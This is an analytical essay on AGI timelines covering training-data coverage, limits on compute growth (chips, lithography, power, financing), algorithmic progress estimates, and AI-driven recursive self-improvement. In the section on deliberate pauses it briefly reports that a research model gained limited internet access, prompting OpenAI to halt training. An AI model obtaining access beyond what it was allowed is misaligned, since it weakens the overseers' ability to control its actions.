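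Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't fix a lack of data, because a model can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Simulations wouldn't fix it either. AI researchers shut inside a data centre would have to judge their new models by tests, and tests can mislead. Reed reports that human software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable when people aim for it. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new product, because the customers haven't decided yet. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

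Forethought calls this a problem of coverage rather than of the amount or quality of data, and agrees that it is real for today's models. But it distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master either game. Engineers designed the transformer, which most language models use, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. People do physics with brains that evolved for hunting. So automated researchers could develop a method that learns from few examples, test it on very different kinds of computer work, and only then apply it to ordinary jobs.

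Collecting the examples could be quick. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of every job. OpenAI has reportedly already paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and 姚 describes a firm, Mecka AI, that has people wear sensors while they make coffee or repair equipment, to produce training data for robots. Forethought is more doubtful that employers would share their data, which may be their main advantage over competitors. But it expects enough of them to agree, perhaps under exclusive contracts, for AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of very rapid progress in AI research.

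Reed makes a good case that, with current methods, skill at code doesn't transfer easily to other tasks. Developers still build many training tasks by hand, with a single weakness sometimes taking an engineer a week, and they would have little reason to do this if skill at code transferred easily. But the missing data may not stay missing, and Reed expects companies to gather it as they put AI to work. Forethought gives a good reason to expect better learning methods to transfer, though its argument relies on a method nobody has built yet.

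The plan to record workers would also miss the results of decisions that take years to succeed or fail. A thousand people working for four months produce 300 years of activity, but no recording would show both a decision and its result if the result takes two years. Company archives could supply some of these examples. Human managers learn from only a handful of them, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people could probably do the same. The one-year estimate is therefore possible but optimistic, especially for work with slow feedback.

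### What a shortage would do to the date

A lack of data would stop progress altogether only if every substitute failed, and one substitute, checked data that models generate themselves, has already worked in mathematics and programming. A slowdown is more likely. Forethought expects two further problems once AI does most AI research: models will run out of expert work to imitate and have to produce examples better than any human's, and they will have to master new techniques without the millions of human-written pages that explain today's. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a rapid burst of AI-driven progress.

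The larger effect is on which abilities come first. Automated Coder needs data that companies already have in abundance or can generate and check, so a shortage of human text should hardly delay it. The effect on Superhuman AI Researcher is less certain, because few records show how good researchers choose their experiments, though AI companies can record their own staff. LEAP's definition of AGI requires strong performance in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, including those where results take years and employers keep their records private. A forecaster who finds Reed's argument even partly convincing should keep the same dates for Automated Coder, but move the median date for LEAP's version of AGI later and give more probability to very late dates.

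## How long can computing power keep growing, and what could interrupt it?

Most ways to deal with a shortage of training text use more computing power, and so do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Any forecast that extends recent trends therefore assumes that companies can keep adding chips and the electricity and money to run them.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year for the rest of the decade. That would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow by then:

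| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, drawn from many sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

The last limit exists because training adjusts a model in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Past a certain point, extra chips don't make the run finish sooner.

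Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the first constraint. It estimated the power needed by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and the run to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or around 6 gigawatts.

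### Growth since 2024

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

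The useful work these chips can do has grown faster than their raw compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had risen 2.6-fold.

The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute. If their combined compute started at 20% of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total tripled each year, their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

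AI chips have also taken a growing share of factory capacity, displacing phone chips, and AI companies have devoted a growing share of their compute to training. None of these shares can pass 100%, and once they stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips.

### From memory chips to lithography machines

An AI chip combines a processor with fast memory through a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became scarcer, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest memory maker.

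Processors could be the next bottleneck. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced ones. Epoch AI estimated that the four main designers of AI chips used only about 12% of advanced processor production in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. But 80,000 Hours now puts AI's share of the most advanced capacity at around half.

The gap between these figures changes the date when AI would need every wafer produced by only about a year. If AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips improve by 30% a year, AI needs about 1.9 times as many wafers each year. If total wafer production stayed the same, AI would use all of it by late 2027 on 80,000 Hours' figure, and by autumn 2028 on Epoch AI's. After that, growth would depend on new chip factories, which take two to three years to build, whereas Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight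 months.

New factories need lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a wafer with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them in any quantity. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that ASML would be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He calculated the ceiling as follows:

1. Enough Rubin chips to fill a one-gigawatt data centre take about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers. Each wafer goes through a lithography machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other parts raise the total to about 2 million.
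2. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. Producing a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.
3. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML makes about 70 a year and should reach a little over 100 by 2030, for a total of around 700.
4. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, if nobody used the machines for anything else.

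The supply of ASML's machines is unlikely to stop AI's growth in the next two or three years. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025, which was 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, so the world had roughly 13 to 19 gigawatts. The machines in use in 2030 could in principle make enough chips each year for more than ten times that capacity. The supply of machines would slow AI's growth later, because the number in use is growing by only about 20% a year.

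ASML can't easily build machines faster. Each one costs $300 million to $400 million. To produce the light, a laser must hit falling droplets of tin three times, and the lenses come from specialists such as Carl Zeiss. These suppliers have lived through many booms and slumps and have not tried to expand on a large scale. But Dylan Patel left out improvements in the machines' speed, so his ceiling may be too low.

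### Electricity, building time and money

Electricity now looks less restrictive than it did in 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level, and ten times as many chips would use 40% or more. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but in 2024 new US plants waited about five years to join the grid, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete.

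But AI companies can afford expensive power. Epoch AI estimated that even if developers paid for all the new power stations themselves, electricity would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. So far, construction has kept pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated these waiting times:

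| What a company needs | Wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | almost none |
| Tens of thousands of its own chips | half a year |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors will probably increase their spending in steps and wait to see what each step earns, rather than commit a trillion dollars at once, so longer building times slow the whole sequence. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of chips was then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push this to about 2035.

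The leading companies had not slowed by autumn 2026. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the trend the forecast started from. The forecast may still prove right, because companies haven't yet reached the scale at which they need new chip factories.

Whether investors can pay for that scale is disputed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres. Anthropic announced the plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided nearly all of the money. The largest part, $34.5 billion, paid for chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies those chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed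 part pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concluded that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth.

The Information took the opposite view, calling capital the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips. It said that meeting the data-centre demand the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 would cost nearly $7 trillion.

The two views may be right about different years. Lenders have readily provided tens of billions of dollars, but total spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. Epoch AI calculates that if companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, spending would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth in computing power. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean spending $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly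 8% of today's world economy. Investors would not provide that much unless AI were already speeding up economic growth a great deal.

### What a slowdown would look like

80,000 Hours has worked out a case in which lithography becomes the main limit. From 2029 the number of chips produced grows by only 20% a year, and each chip gets 30% better. Compute then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which follows newer work by the AI Futures Project, expects an even sharper slowdown, to 1.25-fold growth by 2031, also mainly because of ASML's machines. The table shows how long a tenfold increase would take at each rate:

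| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | recent growth in total AI compute | 2.1 years |
| 2.5× | growth in chip sales since 2024 | 2.5 years |
| 1.56× | 80,000 Hours' slowdown case | 5.2 years |
| 1.25× | Europe 2031's rate for 2031 | 10.3 years |

AI progress would slow somewhat less than compute growth, because algorithms would still improve. 80,000 Hours estimates that two years' worth of recent progress would take three to five years, and a rough calculation gives the same range. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 81-fold in two years. If compute grew only 1.56-fold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the same gain would take just under three years. It would take five years if algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute, which is plausible because researchers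 need compute to test their ideas. 80,000 Hours thinks the same progress could take up to seven years if growth in the number of researchers also slowed dramatically.

High revenue could well prevent much of this. The lithography machines needed to produce a gigawatt of AI chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on new factories and equipment over the past five years. If AI earned trillions of dollars, its developers could pay several times the current price for electricity, outbid every phone maker for wafers, and fund new production lines at each supplier.

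However, higher spending takes years to produce more chips. If AI revenue reached trillions of dollars in 2029 and chipmakers then ordered new factories, most of the extra chips would arrive between 2031 and 2034. Suppliers could start earlier if they trusted demand forecasts, but Dylan Patel says they constantly tell him his are too high. High revenue would probably shorten a slowdown around 2030 without preventing it.

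### Is AGI likeliest before the early 2030s?

Many forecasters expect compute growth to slow after about 2028. 80,000 Hours infers from this that AGI is most likely to arrive while compute and the research workforce are growing fastest. If AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, its chance of arriving in any given later year drops substantially. 80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 40% chance of transformative AI within the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower path that gets there before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. Lifland's December 2025 forecast had a similar shape, with a long tail of late dates.

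To test this inference, suppose each further tenfold increase in effective compute is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. The chance of AGI in any year then depends on how much effective compute grows that year. If that chance is 10% a year at today's pace, in 80,000 Hours' slowdown case it would fall to about 7% if algorithms kept improving at the current rate, or to 4% if their improvement slowed in proportion.

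So the annual chance of AGI falls but doesn't collapse. From 2027 to the end of 2030, it would total 40%. At 4% a year, the next ten years would add another 40%. Someone can accept the whole argument about bottlenecks and still think AGI is more likely to arrive after 2030 than before. The claim that AGI will arrive either now or not for decades is stronger, and it needs a much sharper slowdown than the 1.56-fold case.

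The assumption of equal chances matters too. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs ten times today's compute would expect it around 2029 whether or not growth slows later. One who thinks it needs 10,000 times as much, without better algorithms, would expect it around 2035 if compute kept tripling each year, but around 2041 if growth slowed after 2030. For that forecaster, the most likely years come well after the slowdown begins.

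AGI may also require something other than more compute. 80,000 Hours notes that fundamental advances such as deep learning have come about once a decade. If AGI needs another such advance, its arrival depends less directly on chip production, although more compute would help researchers find that advance. If AGI depends on robots or on years of data from real businesses, the chance of reaching it could even rise during the 2030s. The inference that slower compute growth would make AGI less likely in that decade is strongest for a forecaster who thinks current methods need only a few more rounds of scaling.

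### The cost of running models

AI companies pay to run their models as well as to train them. Most software costs almost nothing extra to serve to another user, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that ten times as much use of an AI model costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described how demand outgrew Anthropic's servers in April, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. Companies also have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have.

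Cost is not much of an obstacle for a single task. Redwood Research's figure for AI is about 3% of the human cost. LEAP's definition of AGI allows a system to cost five times as much as a person, so models could become over 160 times more expensive relative to people and still meet that limit. Jobs messier than software may need far more reasoning and supervision, but even if that made AI ten times as expensive, it would still be cheaper than people.

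The total supply of compute is more restrictive. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If AI could do any job at 3% of the human cost, it could replace the work of an employee who costs $100,000 a year for about $3,000, and Anthropic's whole budget would pay for the equivalent of about 13 million such employees. That would be a huge workforce for one company, but it is less than 0.5% of the world's more than three billion workers. The budget also has to cover training and research. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for users.

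In May, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI also found that the price of renting chips had risen by about 30% in 2026. A shortage like this would limit how many jobs the first AGI could do, and so delay large economic effects. It would have less effect on when such a system first exists, and could even bring that date forward, since paying customers are why lenders fund new data centres.

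### War, recession and deliberate pauses

All of this assumes that nothing interrupts the supply chain. The most serious physical risk is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion before 2030 at 25%. 80,000 Hours expects that an invasion would destroy most of those factories and stop the supply of AI chips.

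Research would continue on chips companies had already installed. 80,000 Hours thinks new American factories could restore supply within a couple of years. That looks optimistic compared with Epoch AI's figure of four to five years for a new factory, although TSMC already has a plant in Arizona to build on. A war might also lead governments to spend far more on AI.

A recession or a loss of confidence among investors could happen with much less warning. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. In June Epoch AI projected that five big technology companies would start spending more on buildings and equipment than their operations generate in cash in the third quarter of 2026. They would then depend more on lenders. Suppliers such as Broadcom have also guaranteed their customers' debts, so one company's failure could damage several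 others.

Even if spending stopped growing, the world's stock of AI compute would keep growing. The stock tripled in 2025, so the industry added two units for every one that existed at the start of the year. If the industry kept adding two units a year, the stock would grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, not counting better chips or old ones wearing out. A slump would delay AGI by more than a year or two only if it cut chip purchases deeply or lasted several years.

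Companies can also choose to pause their work, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The two pauses add up to less than four weeks. Even if they had stopped all progress at the company, they would have delayed it by less than a quarter of the time METR's time horizon takes to double.

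Longer pauses would delay AGI by less than their own length if chip production continued. If every company stopped training for a year while the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, they would restart with far more compute and could make up some of the lost time. A limit on making or installing chips would prevent this buildup. A pause by only one company would delay AGI even less than a pause by all of them, because its competitors would keep training.

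Regulation could last longer than any voluntary pause, and 80,000 Hours considers it one of the two biggest reasons to expect slower progress. But 80,000 Hours also thinks even a severe crackdown would probably delay AGI rather than prevent it, because the military and economic advantages would be so large. Anyone who uses Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 as an overall prediction has to add their own estimate of how likely a deliberate slowdown is. Anthropic's recent delay suggests that this estimate should not be close to zero.

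## Are better algorithms getting harder to find?

If growth in computing power slows after 2028, AI progress will depend more on better algorithms. Forecasts that extend recent trends usually assume algorithms will keep improving about threefold a year. That rate is much less certain than the growth in chips, and it may depend on a research workforce that can't keep growing as it has.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

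Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one year's methods take 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to reach a certain loss and the next year's take 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, algorithms have improved 2.5-fold. Training models with old and new methods side by side would measure this directly, but it is expensive at full scale, so the best-known estimate comes from old published results.

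Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year, so that a parameter or token could count for more in a newer model. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year and a 180-fold gain over five years, with a five-year range of 20-fold to 4,000-fold.

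Newer models were also bigger, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and date on loss statistically. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for this might cut the estimated total about tenfold. They also ran experiments to find out which inventions produced the gains.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

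Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions one at a time. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho's team had estimated.

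Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Before 2017 the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens directly. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's efficiency lead grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the two curves gives a lead of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

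The change from Kaplan's split of compute between model size and text to Chinchilla's multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at 2023 levels, and this factor also grows with scale. Everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6. Together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total, measured in orders of magnitude.

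These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla was 2,400 times bigger. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the 352-fold figure. But the small-scale results don't depend on the extrapolation, and Patel and Han also found slower progress at small scale. Their 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from training recipes were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

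If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older models a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. The models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Compared with LSTMs, the company's algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year, because the transformer's lead grows with compute. They show no improvement over ordinary transformers, because their efficiency advantage stays at a factor of two. The company hasn't invented anything new, so a forecaster who reads the 63% as a rate of invention will wrongly expect it to continue even if compute stops growing.

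In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this bias to be small in AI companies' own figures, because the companies probably compare each model with a recent one. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so algorithms seem to have improved 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the new methods on 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match that model, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

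Davidson thinks a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress only modestly. Gundlach and colleagues think it might slow progress substantially, partly because researchers need large training runs to discover which ideas work at scale. We can't yet tell who is right, because the Gundlach study stops at 2023 and AI companies don't publish the comparison Davidson describes.

The disagreement about how fast algorithms improve has a limited effect on dates while compute grows fourfold a year. If algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold, a 250,000-fold increase in effective compute takes just under six years instead of five. The disagreement matters more in 80,000 Hours' slowdown case, where compute grows only 1.56-fold a year. The same increase then takes eight years at the faster rate of algorithmic improvement and ten and a half at the slower one.

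### More researchers for the same pace

Economists have a more general reason to expect a slowdown. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the rate of progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it. Progress per researcher was falling in nearly all of them. Chipmakers had kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers had to double about every ten years to maintain that pace. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

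Better algorithms may get harder to find because researchers use up the easiest ideas first, and because newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. In AI, the search may be harder still if the remaining improvements help only very large models, because each test then costs more.

Chips are also the best example of harder ideas *not* slowing progress, since the industry kept hiring. AI companies have hired much faster. OpenAI had about 300 people in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025, which means that its staff doubled every 12 to 15 months. Suppose that this growth was what it took to improve algorithms threefold a year. Each doubling of the workforce then sustained a gain of about 3.6-fold, and slower hiring would eventually mean slower progress:

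| Staff double every | Staff in March 2030 | Staff in March 2035 | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 59,000 | 1.1 million | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 17,000 | 96,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 4 years | 7,100 | 17,000 | 1.4-fold |
| 10 years | 4,200 | 6,000 | 1.1-fold |

Employing 1.1 million people at $500,000 each would cost more than ten times OpenAI's current annual revenue. Long before 2035, the company would therefore have to accept slower progress, find a cheaper source of research or become far richer.

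The table probably overstates the danger of a slowdown. It attributes all of the progress to people, although the compute available for experiments was also growing quickly. Many of OpenAI's staff don't do research, and the pace would fall only gradually after hiring slowed. Companies could also add AI researchers instead of people. It is harder to dispute that slower hiring would tend to slow progress, and no company can multiply its staff by ten every four years for long.

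A new kind of research can also make progress easier for a while. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which let researchers gain more from the same effort. He thinks reinforcement learning's share is small if AI's own contribution to research explains most of the speed-up.

The gain from reinforcement learning was large and hardly appears in estimates of pretraining efficiency. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, released 11 months later. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and o3 scored 149. Models without reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so a 22-point gain would have taken more than three years at that pace.

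### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's gains from pretraining have grown, when they should be shrinking if researchers were running out of ways to improve it. On 22 November, Pachocki published results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted the results with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the data put the speedup between four and ten times.

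GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with around three years at the old one.

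Loss can fall because of better algorithms, better data or more compute, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute each model took. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss that training can remove. If the same holds for OpenAI's code and the unavoidable part of the loss is 0.3, cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes roughly five times the effective compute. If the unavoidable part is 0.6, it takes roughly 40 times, and nobody outside the company knows which value is closer.

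Much of that could have come from chips. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in 2025. A company that grew at that pace for two years without enlarging its pretraining runs could then make one 16 times larger in one step. This is close to what gw thinks happened. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as bringing together two years of research. The curve bends at almost exactly that time. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but considers it the leading one.

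The ratio of seven also depends on how little loss fell in the earlier years. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then, as Mowshowitz observed, hardly changed until GPT-5.2. Any reasonable progress would look fast next to that. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

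Part of the flat stretch may not be real. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company didn't correct for this. If the new system divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to guess, and the average loss rises even though the model predicts the code just as well. With 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the old rate and make the later fall look more sudden.

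Even if we take the record at face value, it is little evidence of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' claim is about progress *per unit of research*. OpenAI had many more researchers in 2026 than in 2022, and if gw is right, some of what they achieved in 2024 and 2025 shows up only in 2026. To test the claim, we would need figures for research effort as well as loss. Forecasters who extend the 2026 rate assume that it isn't a one-time release of delayed gains, and nine months of data can't support that assumption.

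### Advances that come once a decade

Companies find small improvements often enough to form a trend, and one disappointing idea makes little difference to the total. These improvements include better ways to filter data, set the size of each training step or keep long runs stable. But the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, again in orders of magnitude. A curve that looks smooth over a decade may therefore mostly reflect one invention and the growing compute that companies applied to it.

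Such advances are too rare to extrapolate from. 80,000 Hours estimates that they come about once a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 63%. But the rate depends on which advances a forecaster counts. Counting deep learning in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024 gives three in about twelve years, which raises the chance to 92%. If AGI needs two more such advances, the chance of getting both within ten years is 26% at the first rate and 71% at the second. More researchers and compute may well speed them up, but three cases are too few to measure by how much.

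Even past advances are hard to date. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers in the 1980s, but the method became popular only in 2012, when they had enough data and fast enough chips. The transformer was much less valuable at the scale of 2017 models than at later, larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, and a company that tests its ideas on small models would discard them. The next such advance could therefore already be published but unrecognized because nobody has trained a large enough model to show its value.

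## Can AI speed up its own development?

AI companies can't keep doubling their research staff every year or so, but they can have AI do more of the research. If each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner, progress could speed up without extra staff. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made this argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this process *recursive self-improvement*. Yudkowsky popularised the term, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

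### When the loop speeds up

Good's argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. To see which effect wins, suppose that AI does all the research and that the company never adds chips. The outcome then depends on one ratio:

r = doublings of software efficiency / doublings of research effort

Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets out of its chips, and research effort is the total amount of research done so far. If doubling that total makes the software four times as efficient, *r* is 2.

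Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the last, so it takes 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2 times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

| r | Length of each doubling (months) | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
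|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

In the top row, efficiency would become infinite after about 20 months. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall at some point, or something else, such as the time it takes to train a new model, would limit the pace of improvement.

Nobody knows *r* for AI research. OpenAI's staff doubled about every 14 months while algorithms improved roughly threefold a year, which gives an *r* of about 1.85 if staff were the only input. But the company's computing power also grew about fourfold a year, and researchers need it to test their ideas. If people and compute matter equally, *r* falls to about 1.1. The threshold also rises from 1 to 2, because doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips multiplies research effort by only 1.4. So the same data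 put *r* well above the threshold or well below it, depending on how much experiments matter.

Better algorithms also let many experiments use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This lowers the threshold further, but it helps less if researchers have to test an idea on a very large model to know whether it works.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

AI can start speeding up its own development long before it does all the research. The most detailed look at whether this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic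 gave them free use of its models. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

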